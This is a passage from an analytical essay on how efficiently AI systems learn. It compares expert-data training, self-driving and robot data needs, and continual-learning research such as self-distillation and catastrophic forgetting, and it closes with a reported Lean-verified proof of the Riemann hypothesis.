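In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel used this industry to pose a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job, teaching them in advance is pointless, and if they won't, the need to do so is a sign that AGI is distant. He quoted Beren Millidge, who compared the industry to the age of expert systems, except that experts now supply worked examples of their reasoning instead of helping to write rules. Millidge had come to expect AGI slightly later, because a system that needs so much carefully prepared teaching seems to lack the central part of learning.

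The usual reply is that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, but this answers the first half of the dilemma only if the company recovers the money quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and about $46 billion a year at the second quarter's pace. Anthropic keeps an estimated 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. If the middle case above raised revenue by a tenth, it would bring in about $3.9 billion a year after that cost and pay for itself within twelve months. A company would therefore be right to buy even if it expected models to learn on the job in two years, so the purchases show only that the companies don't expect such models within months.

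Patel had also used revenue as evidence. He wrote that the laboratories earned about four orders of magnitude less than knowledge workers, and he blamed the models' abilities rather than slow adoption. Anthropic's $46 billion in revenue is a little over 200 times smaller than the $10 trillion in wages, a gap of between two and three orders of magnitude for one company. Teaching skills in advance has proved worth much more than the word "pointless" suggests, though that doesn't show whether the models can learn a job by themselves.

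Some people who expect AGI soon gave Patel a different answer. In their view, companies need all this training to build an automated AI researcher, and millions of copies of that researcher will then solve the learning problem. Patel replied that automating Ilya Sutskever doesn't require teaching a model a consultant's PowerPoint skills. That is true, but a company may also want the revenue from automating consulting work, not least to fund its research.

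Mechanize hopes that broad practice will itself produce a better learner, and this is the reply that matters most for generality. Patel describes this hope fairly in the later essay. Such a model might learn to orient itself in an unfamiliar job, try different approaches and recover from mistakes within one session. It then wouldn't matter that its training had been wildly inefficient. The second half of the dilemma would also fail, because the purchases that looked like a substitute for learning would have produced the ability to learn.

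Against this, Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when customers use it with long ones. Patel asks how practice will carry over from office tasks to founding a business if it doesn't even carry over from short jobs to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Surge's experiment is mild evidence against his view, since Kimi did better on coding jobs far longer than any it had practised. Rane, whose company sells this training, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but there are "fundamental limitations".

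Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, seems to expect plenty of work teaching AI models. He told The San Francisco Standard (*San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job*, 2025) that people would spend the next decade teaching machines to do knowledge work. A year later, he wrote in a blog post reported by PYMNTS (*Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026) that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models grow more capable. He has a financial incentive to tell investors this. If he is right, though, it casts doubt on the hope that practice will make models better learners, because a better learner ought to need fewer lessons in its next occupation.

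Prices may be rising only because developers are buying harder exercises in the old domains, so the increase can't settle this question. A more informative test would compare how many training tasks a 2024 model and a 2026 model each need to reach a professional standard in an occupation that suppliers haven't covered, but no AI company has published such a comparison.

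## Driving and robots: skills that text does not teach

Self-driving companies have come closer to publishing such a comparison. Each city or country they enter is a small new domain, and one company has said how many hours of local driving it needed. Driving also has a human standard that most people know from experience.

### How Waymo trains a driver

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Its cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company at first relied heavily on recordings of people driving its cars. A model can learn from these recordings by predicting what the driver does next, much as a language model learns from text by predicting the next word.

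Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained in a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that imitation isn't enough to teach a model to drive. The model also has to practise in a simulator where the other cars react to what it does. A separate model, the critic, scores its driving to provide rewards and penalties. The critic also searches real trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better versions of those moments, trains the model on them and tests it in simulation before updating the cars. Most of Waymo's real-world data now comes from trips without a human driver.

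General pretraining does teach some driving. Dolgov said that fine-tuning an ordinary image-and-text model to produce a path instead of words can make a car drive well in normal conditions, though the result would still be orders of magnitude short of what a driverless taxi needs. Waymo uses a version of Google's Gemini for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Because Gemini's training text covers fires, Waymo doesn't need thousands of recordings of them.

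### Fifty hours and 270 million miles

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, though Florida requires 50. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles, to test how driving models improve with data. A human safety driver was in control throughout.

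The companies' fleets have covered much more. Waymo counts 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software, which they must supervise, according to Particle's *Tesla FSD Passes 10 Billion Miles With Consumer Autonomy Still Distant*.

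Patel argues that the gap remains at least a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold even after counting the teenager's sixteen years of physical experience. Sixteen waking hours a day for sixteen years is about 93,000 hours. The table is based on assumed average speeds of 12.5 miles an hour for Waymo's cars, as in the research dataset, and 30 for Tesla's. It uses 20 billion for "tens of billions."

| Machine's experience | Hours | Multiple of 50 hours' practice | Multiple of practice plus 16 years awake |
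|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's research dataset | 447,000 | 9,000 | 5 |
| Waymo's driverless miles | 22 million | 430,000 | 230 |
| Tesla's supervised miles | 330 million | 6.7 million | 3,600 |
| Waymo's simulated miles | 1.6 billion | 32 million | 17,000 |

So Patel's claim holds for Tesla's miles and for simulation, but not for Waymo's driving on real roads. The last column probably favors the machines too much, because the model in Waymo's study didn't have to learn to see. Other software had already turned the scene into a list of vehicles, pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights, and the model only had to predict how everyone would move. Teenagers learn a good deal about how people move in their first sixteen years, but they spend much of that time on skills this model didn't have to learn, or on things like algebra that have little to do with driving.

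Other differences make the machines look worse than they are. Waymo's total mileage is more than its cars needed to learn to drive, because they kept adding miles after they could drive well. The cars also reach a higher standard than a new driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they have 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers.

Proving such a record takes a lot of driving, however quickly the driver learned. Tesla estimates that an average American driver has a major collision every 660,000 miles, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. At that rate, a company would have to drive 6.6 million miles to see ten major collisions, and 66 million if its cars were ten times safer.

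Rare events are better evidence of slow learning. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, or about 900,000 miles each. A hazard that occurs once in a million miles would appear about 270 times in Waymo's records, while most people would meet it once or never, and would usually have to cope with it the first time. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same computing budget, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needs correspondingly more data. They suspect this is partly because so much of the data shows cars going straight ahead and so little shows anything unusual.

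They also measured how much a model can learn by watching. They trained it only on the surrounding traffic, then tested whether it could predict the path of the Waymo car itself. Ten miles of watching helped as much as two or three miles of demonstration. That is useful transfer, and teenagers learning to drive have also spent years watching traffic as passengers. But every recording came from Waymo's own cars, and footage from other sources might be less useful.

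### Tesla's extra miles

Tesla trails Waymo in driverless travel even though its customers have driven about 37 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars, which suggests that the number of miles is not what matters most. The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reported in July 2026 that Tesla's taxis had carried paying customers only 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car. Waymo had passed 220 million driverless miles by the end of March. According to Electrek, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of data, up from his earlier estimate of 6 billion.

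Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the claim, argues that supervised driving can't replace driverless miles, because the car's mistakes have their full consequences only when nobody is there to correct them. The companies' equipment also differs: Waymo relies on lidar and detailed maps, and Tesla mainly on cameras. We can't tell from their records which difference matters most, but the records do show that a developer can have an enormous amount of data and still lack the right kind. In Davidson's terms, Tesla has a large quantity of data but may be short of quality or coverage.

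### What a new city takes

Waymo starts by mapping each city, as Wessling (2025) reports in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*. On its test trips to new places, specialists drive the cars by hand before the cars begin to drive themselves, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Road Trip Visiting 10+ Cities in 2025* (2025). The company compares the cars' performance with an established baseline and adjusts the software for local peculiarities. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes these peculiarities as "becoming fewer with every city" but does not give their number or the hours of driving or retraining per city.

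Dolgov pointed out that Waymo took about eight years to get from its first driverless trips to serving the public in four cities, then opened in four more on a single day in 2026. But this compares the time spent developing the technology with a launch date. Preparations for the later launches took months and ran in parallel. The fifth version of Waymo's system also learned from data collected across the United States, so Waymo had already done some of the work for later cities.

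Dolgov said Waymo couldn't use its San Francisco driving system in London without collecting data there, specialising the system and validating it. Driving on the left is fairly easy for a computer. Winter is harder, partly because the sensors need heating and cleaning and the car has to control its motion on slippery roads.

Some of the delay before a robotaxi launch has nothing to do with learning. *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) lists testing, permits and training for emergency crews among the work Tesla still had to do in Phoenix and Las Vegas. In San Antonio, Waymo planned to start driverless operation in late 2025, but it took its first riders in 2026 and didn't open the service to everyone until October. It expects its first riders in Toronto in 2028. A company might need very little new data in a city and still spend a year arranging depots, airport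 access and permission to operate.

### Five hundred hours in America

The British company Wayve has published how much local data its driving system needed in a new country, a figure that Waymo leaves out. Wayve trains one large model to drive without detailed maps, with a person ready to take over. Its British-trained system performed poorly at first in the United States. Performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and fortyfold after a further 400, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, a company press release, says those 500 hours took eight weeks to collect and brought performance close to the British level.

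The company's first results in Germany were then three times as good as its first results in the United States. Training on data from all three countries also worked better in each than training on local data alone. These results fit the idea that earlier domains make later ones easier to learn, but Germany may just have been more familiar because Germans, like Americans, drive on the right. The company doesn't define performance in the release, so "three times as good" is hard to interpret.

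Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a broader test, in which the same model drove in 90 cities without retraining. The company had no earlier data from about 13 of them (14 percent). A supervisor sat in the car throughout, and Wayve doesn't say how often that person had to intervene, so the test doesn't show how reliably the model drives without help.

Even so, the 500 hours allow a rough estimate of t, the share of training that earlier training saves. If Wayve's original training took 10,000 hours, t for the move to America was 0.95. If it took as much data as Waymo's research dataset contains, t was about 0.999. If a person needed 50 hours to learn at home and needs perhaps two to get used to driving abroad, their t is 0.96. The system may therefore carry over as large a share of its skill between countries as a person does, but it still needs 250 times as many hours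 for the new country because its n, the number of examples needed to learn from scratch, is far larger.

Driving separates weak transfer from slow learning, two complaints in the learning account that are usually hard to tell apart. Self-driving systems seem to transfer what they learn well within driving, but they need a lot of data to learn it, and their practice has not taught them unrelated tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Driving also supports the knowledge account, since years of expensive data collection produced a driver that people pay to use and that appears to be safer than they are. But the time and money spent are also the best evidence that the driver learned slowly.

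### Learning to move from demonstrations

Vision-language-action models now control most of the robots that might load one. Each starts as a model pretrained on images and text, much like the one Dolgov described for cars. An operator then guides a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands. Each recording comes with an instruction, such as "put the plate in the sink".

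In training, the model receives the images and the instruction and learns to predict the operator's next movements. In use, it typically produces about a second of movement, processes new images and continues. Small errors can add up. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the robot may end up in a position that no operator demonstrated, so recordings of people recovering from mistakes are especially valuable.

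The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested such a model in *π0.5* (2025). The model's training data included about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, but these made up only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other kinds of robot, simpler laboratory tasks, and images and text from the web. Robots running the model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in three homes that weren't in the training data, though they made some mistakes.

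Two comparisons in the paper measure transfer. Performance fell substantially when the researchers left out data from other robots, so practice with one robot body helped with another. Performance in unfamiliar settings also rose as they added training homes. At around 100 homes, it came close to that of a model that had practised in the test setting itself, so for tidying a kitchen, practising in each new home would have added little.

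In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Simar Kareer and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, trained a model on robot data plus video of people using their own hands. Adding the video nearly doubled the robots' performance in situations that only the human video had shown. This worked only after the model had trained on a wide enough variety of scenes, tasks and robots. Broad training let the model learn from a kind of example it couldn't use before, as well as improving its performance on new tasks. This is the sort of change Mechanize hopes for. The evidence comes from a few household tasks, and a company that sells this approach ran the tests.

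### The person at the controls

Patel says a person can learn within hours to operate almost any humanoid or robot arm remotely, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. He cites no study for how fast people learn, but robot companies depend on people learning about that quickly, since they have to train the operators who record their data.

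A person operating a robot arm already knows how to grip a plate and only needs to learn how the controls move the arm, so the fair comparison is with a trained model that gets a new body or a new task. Adapting a driving model to a new vehicle can take little or no new data. Wayve reported an eightfold improvement on a new vehicle after 100 hours of data from it, and Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, says its system moved to a new Volvo model with no new data. Robot hands are harder. Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data and still needed from 5 hours of demonstrations for the simplest new tasks to 100 or more for the hardest. The people who recorded those demonstrations could evidently do the tasks already.

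These gaps are much smaller than the thousands in the driving table, and they may keep shrinking as training broadens. But robot makers have a harder time collecting data than car makers do. A thousand robot operators each working 2,000 hours a year would record 2 million hours in a year. Tesla's customers have driven more than a hundred times that many hours with its software, mostly on journeys they wanted to make anyway. A robot maker can collect data from customers only once its robots are useful enough for people to buy.

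## Learning on the job: knowledge that cannot be collected in advance

Robot makers can record housework in advance because most kitchens require much the same skills. But a new bookkeeper at a small firm has to learn things that no data supplier could have recorded, such as which client always pays late, or why the staff stopped using the old invoice template last Tuesday. These facts matter only in that office, and some will be out of date within weeks.

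Knowledge specific to one firm is the hardest case for the knowledge account. On the middle estimate for office work, practice in one occupation costs a developer about $18 million, which it can recover by selling the skill to thousands of firms. No developer would spend that much to collect the habits of a single firm with fifty employees. The collecting would also never end, because there are millions of firms and they all keep changing.

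Supporters of the knowledge account can reply that developers needn't collect each firm's habits, because they only have to train models in the general skill of learning such things from documents, conversations and mistakes. That may well be possible, but anyone who makes this reply concedes that what matters here is how well a model learns after training.

Researchers call this ability continual learning, which means acquiring lasting skills after deployment without losing earlier ones. It differs from sample efficiency because a system could keep learning for years and still need a million examples for every lesson. A bookkeeper needs both, since the late-paying client may come up only twice a year.

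### Context and weights

A language model can keep something new in its context or in its weights. It can use a fact in its context after a single mention, but it loses the fact when the session ends, unless developers have set it up to save notes or search a database. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he can't form new memories. Changes to the weights last, and the weights take up no more room as the model learns more. But each training example changes them only slightly, so the model usually needs many examples to learn something.

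Dwarkesh Patel compares the two in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, using Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. For every token in its context, the model stores numbers that it consults when it processes later tokens. It has 80 layers, and each one stores eight "keys" and eight "values" per token. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers of two bytes, so one token takes up

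80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB.

The weights take up 16 bits each, and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens. That leaves

(70 billion × 16) / 15 trillion = 0.075 bits per token.

Since 320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, context uses some 35 million times as much memory per token as training does.

The ratio describes memory, though, not how much the model has learned. Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so 17 bits can identify one. Almost everything else in those 320 KB is intermediate results that the model could recompute from the text. Engineers have therefore been able to shrink the store considerably, and Patel doubts that network design is the main obstacle.

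Even so, context takes up a lot of memory over the length of a job. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee hears and reads about 2 million words in six months. English text averages about 1.3 tokens per word, so that is roughly 2.6 million tokens. At Llama 3's rate, one employee's context would fill about 850 GB, about six times the size of the model itself.

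### Learning from a document

Context is only useful if models can learn from it. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can. Experts wrote 500 bodies of material that models couldn't have seen in training, such as the laws and past cases of an invented country or the manual of an invented drone service. Each came with several tasks, for a total of 1,899. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks.

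GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks with the material in front of it, and the average across the models was 17.2 percent. The models did worst, averaging about 12 percent, when they had to work out a rule from experimental data or a simulation. They also did worse as the material got longer. More reasoning helped GPT-5.1 only a little, and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored lower.

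An answer passed only if it met every one of its criteria, which averaged 16.6 per task. A model that met each criterion independently 92 percent of the time would pass only about 25 percent of the tasks. Mistakes tend to cluster, so the models probably met fewer than 92 percent of the criteria, but they evidently understood much more than the 23.7 percent score suggests. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use a command that the drone manual didn't contain, but left a compulsory safety request out of its own plan.

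Dou and colleagues say people learn this way naturally, but their main results compare models only with each other. A person who had to apply sixty pages of unfamiliar law without missing a point might not do well either. The models tested also date from late 2025, before GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games so efficiently, and newer ones would probably score higher.

Better software around the model has not helped much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods gave only limited gains on the same tasks over showing the model all the material. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks, and models that only kept their earlier work in context took three of the top four places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved no more inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents,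 than with plain context, and running it in Claude Code cost about a quarter more.

### Overwriting what the model knew

When a model learns in its weights, negative transfer can also be so severe that a new lesson wipes out much of what the model knew before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and named it catastrophic forgetting. People forget too, but usually gradually. According to Transformer, the brain does better because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly.

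A model's overall score can hide forgetting. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) therefore splits any change in accuracy into two parts measured on the same questions:

change in accuracy = acquisition − forgetting.

An update that corrects 20 answers out of 100 and spoils 15 others raises accuracy by five points, but an employer who relied on those 15 answers would not consider it an improvement.

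In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that Zorvathine, an imaginary metal, melts when it cools below −10 °C. The test questions asked the model to repeat the fact and to use it, for example by saying whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

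Some models trained on the same statement of each fact, repeated in two formats. They could usually say something relevant about a new fact but often failed to answer the question. Others trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, and used the facts much better. The difference grew as the models were taught more facts. After the twentieth fact, the models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46 percent for those trained on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the scores were 3 and 37 percent.

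How well the model retained an old fact depended on how the researchers taught it later ones. When ten later facts came as repeated statements, the model kept 8 or 9 percent accuracy on the original fact, and when they came as varied examples, it kept 44 to 48 percent. How the researchers had taught the original fact made no clear difference. Some trace of the lost facts remained, because even when a model failed every question about a fact, it still assigned the original statement a much higher probability than it had before training. More than two thirds of its wrong answers contained something from a later lesson.

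O'Neill and colleagues point out that repetition changed the weights more than varied practice did, which may account for some of the forgetting. Their facts also deliberately contradicted what the models already knew, and the largest model had only 8 billion weights. But the test used only twenty facts, fewer than a bookkeeper learns on the first morning. In another test, reported in *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model learned four batches of 500 facts in turn and kept 31 percent of its recall of the first batch.

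Training on varied material also helps models learn news. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented events from 2030 to 2035, such as a Brazilian World Cup win, and had one language model write articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about them for other models to train on. Inc. Russia reports that this raised Gemma 3's accuracy to 79 percent, compared with 54 percent for one of the best alternative methods. Looking up exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, in a database still worked better. A firm should probably keep its price list in a database too, and use training to teach the model habits and judgement.

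### Self-distillation, step by step

If a model learns well in context but forgets, and learns slowly in its weights but retains what it learns, the obvious idea is to move lessons from context into the weights. On-policy self-distillation does this by training the model to act the same way without notes in its context as it did with them.

Suppose a model has worked at the bookkeeper's firm for a week and has noted that a client named Hartmann pays in euros. The training program runs the same model in two roles, student and teacher. The student sees only a request, such as "Write Hartmann's March invoice", while the teacher also sees the week's notes.

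The student writes an invoice. The teacher doesn't write one. Instead, it goes through the student's invoice and, at each position, gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the next token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this can work because a model sometimes judges a text better than it could write one unaided. Where the invoice names the currency, the probabilities might be:

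| Next token | Student, without notes | Teacher, with notes |
|---|---|---|
| dollars | 70% | 3% |
| euros | 20% | 95% |
| anything else | 10% | 2% |

The program measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted here by the student's:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.03) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.02) ≈ 2.05.

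It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this number. The student's and teacher's predictions for the words "Total due" are nearly identical, so the divergence there is close to zero and those words hardly change the weights. Nearly all of the correction comes from the currency. After enough practice on such requests, the model writes "euros" without the notes.

Patel sees two advantages of this method over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nobody has to write an automatic check, and the student gets a correction at every token instead of one score at the end. He also thinks the method beats training the model to reproduce the whole week's transcript, because nobody gets better at a job by memorising every conversation. One weakness is that after the student makes a serious mistake, the teacher has to comment on the rest of a flawed text. A possible remedy Patel mentions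 is to have the teacher rewrite the text from the mistake onwards.

The method can't teach more than the model learned in the session, because the teacher is the same model with notes. If the teacher overlooked a rule in the firm's manual, as models often did in CL-bench, the student will overlook it too.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tried the method with expert demonstrations in place of notes. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42 percent of a set of tool-use tasks unaided and all of them when given the right demonstration, so the model with a demonstration was a good teacher for the model without one. They then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations made it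 lose much of each skill as soon as training on the next began.

They also trained a model on Wikipedia articles about 2025 natural disasters. It answered 89 percent of questions correctly in every detail, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9 percent after further pretraining on the articles. A model that could look up the right article scored 91 percent.

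Self-distillation took about two and a half times as much computing power as ordinary fine-tuning. It worked better with larger models, which learn more from a demonstration, and a 3-billion-weight model did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained this way still forgot some of what they had learned before. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary conversations with users to future work, but a model at the bookkeeper's firm would have little else to learn from.

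O'Neill and colleagues got a less favourable result. After twenty facts, on-policy self-distillation left their model with 27 to 31 percent accuracy on the earlier ones, compared with 46 percent for ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) may explain part of this. In 1,200 training runs on two small models, ordinary fine-tuning usually taught a new task best but damaged more of the model's existing knowledge. On tasks that contradicted what the model had already learned, such as arithmetic in base nine, the student learned much less from practising on its own attempts than on the teacher's. O'Neill's facts also contradicted the model's existing knowledge. Many lessons at work do too, as when a firm's financial year starts in February and the model has to override its usual assumption.

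### Simulated practice and 400 million requests

Patel's other suggestion, which he calls dreaming, is more speculative. A model would build a simulation of its workplace and practise there between sessions, getting thousands of attempts out of a few real events. He cites EfficientZero, which plays dozens of simulated games for every real move and would probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours.

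An Atari game is much easier to simulate than an office. A simulated Hartmann will behave as the model already predicts he would, so practice could make the model quicker at handling him but couldn't reveal that he has changed banks. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience, make a more general objection. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

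One commercial product already learns from its users continuously. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers as they type, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. So a company can keep updating a model in daily use without ruining it. But Cursor Tab learns only one thing, from all its users together, and it isn't very sample-efficient. A busy programmer who accepts or rejects 500 suggestions a day would judge 125,000 in a working year, and the whole system handles that many requests in about 27 seconds. Its success doesn't show that a model could learn one programmer's preferences from that programmer's share of the data.

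Learning from users also carries a risk. If every piece of feedback changed a shared model, people could deliberately teach it to be racist, as Transformer points out. Keeping what the model learns from each customer separate would limit the damage. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this practical by leaving the main weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, which take up about as much memory as a short phone video. LoRA works for modest adjustments but not for large new skills.

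### A different kind of learner

Sutton thinks the phrase "continual learning" is a sign that the field has gone wrong, because all learning in people and animals is continual. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method he, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published in 2024. It keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units during training. They designed it mainly for a related problem, in which networks that train for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, so its success there doesn't prove that it cures forgetting in a large language model.

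In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik argue that today's models learn almost nothing after deployment because engineers do the important parts of learning for them. Engineers choose the data, decide when to switch from prediction to practice, and notice when something has gone wrong. They propose building these decisions into the machine. System A would learn by watching and predicting, much as in pretraining. System B would learn by acting, as in reinforcement learning. System M would monitor signals such as surprise and uncertainty and decide which of the two should learn, and from what.

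At the bookkeeper's firm, System M might detect that the model keeps guessing wrong about who approves invoices. It would then have the model watch a colleague handle the next few, or ask her, before trying again. Current models can ask questions too, but the answers don't change their weights.

Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint. They want System M to be largely fixed, like an animal's instincts. To find a good version, developers would run millions of simulated lifetimes and keep the versions that produce the fastest learners, as The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* explains. This would take enormous computing power and fast simulators with realistic physics and social behaviour. If Sutton and Javed are right about simulators, an instinct for learning that evolved in a simulator might not suit a real office. Dupoux and colleagues' explanation of why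 AI systems don't learn on their own is convincing, but nobody has yet shown that their design works.

### Whether long contexts are enough

Some researchers think the problem will fade as contexts grow. People often say that new employees take six months to become useful, and Patel describes the hope that those six months could fit into a model's context. The earlier estimate puts six months at about 2.6 million tokens, close to the roughly 2 million that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already accept. An agent that also reads files and web pages would fill that context much sooner.

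Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI considers continual learning a tempting distraction. He expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from how people learn. Astra succeeded at unfamiliar games without any change to its weights, which supports him to some extent. CL-bench is evidence against his view, because models became less reliable as the material got longer, well before it filled their context windows.

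Patel's main objection is that context can't keep growing indefinitely for every user, and that people don't learn this way, since they forget most of what they hear and keep the useful part. By his estimate, serving customers takes up 30 to 50 percent of a laboratory's computing power, yet what a model learns in one firm's context doesn't improve its work elsewhere. He hopes that by the end of 2027 a model will work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down, and that after a thumbs up the developer will distil what it learned that week into its weights.

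In the meantime, long contexts and a searchable archive can help a firm a good deal, particularly with written knowledge. They help less with tacit skills. Patel likens passing notes from one session to the next to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner play once, write down what went wrong and give the notes to the next beginner.

### What limits agents first

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with Patel in 2025 that learning on the job is very valuable, but thought AI agents usually hit other limits first. At the time, they couldn't match programmers given three hours for a task, mostly because they got confused or managed their work badly, and three hours leaves little time to learn a job anyway. He also thought the difference between how people and models learn was a matter of degree. People notice whether something went well and learn a lot from it, while models judge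 their own work less reliably and learn less from each correction.

The failures researchers have since described in coding and computer use mostly fit his view. Agents missed instructions or didn't check their results, and training in advance reduced these mistakes. But those tests supply clear instructions and all the necessary files, so they could hardly have revealed an inability to learn how a particular firm works. As agents get better at such tasks, this inability should account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

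Greenblatt expected developers to compensate for poor sample efficiency with more data, more computing power and the ability to teach every copy of a model at once. That works well for accounting in general, but it is much less promising for Hartmann's invoices, since only one copy will ever need information about them.

### The predictions for 2026

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas predicted it would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

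On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a method with a scheduled "sleep" phase, in which a model moves recent information from short-term memory into newly activated weights instead of overwriting old ones, then trains on examples it has generated itself. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model learned several unfamiliar languages one after another with almost no loss of the earlier ones. The article says Google might one day ship the method, and describes the knowledge in Google's current models as frozen at a cutoff date.

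In November, researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) gives the best result as a rise from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on mathematics problems. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. No one had independently repeated the experiment.

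On this evidence, Douglas's prediction was too optimistic, unless long contexts and saved notes count as a satisfying solution. Amodei's remark fits the evidence better, because fairly simple changes, such as varying the examples or letting the model teach itself, removed much of the forgetting. But most of these experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and the lessons were facts and test questions that researchers had prepared. None of the experiments tested whether a model got better at a job over six months in a real workplace.

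## Mathematics and AI research: whether systems can go beyond their training data

Mathematics is a good test of the common criticism that language models only recall or rearrange what people have already written. Books and journals hold most of what the field knows, so a mathematician needs hardly any inside knowledge, whereas a bookkeeper at a small firm needs facts that exist only there. A computer can also check a finished proof.

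### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros matter because they control how far the number of primes strays from the standard estimate. For primes below a trillion, the estimate is about 37.6 billion and misses by only some 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below x never grows much faster than √x.

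Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption.

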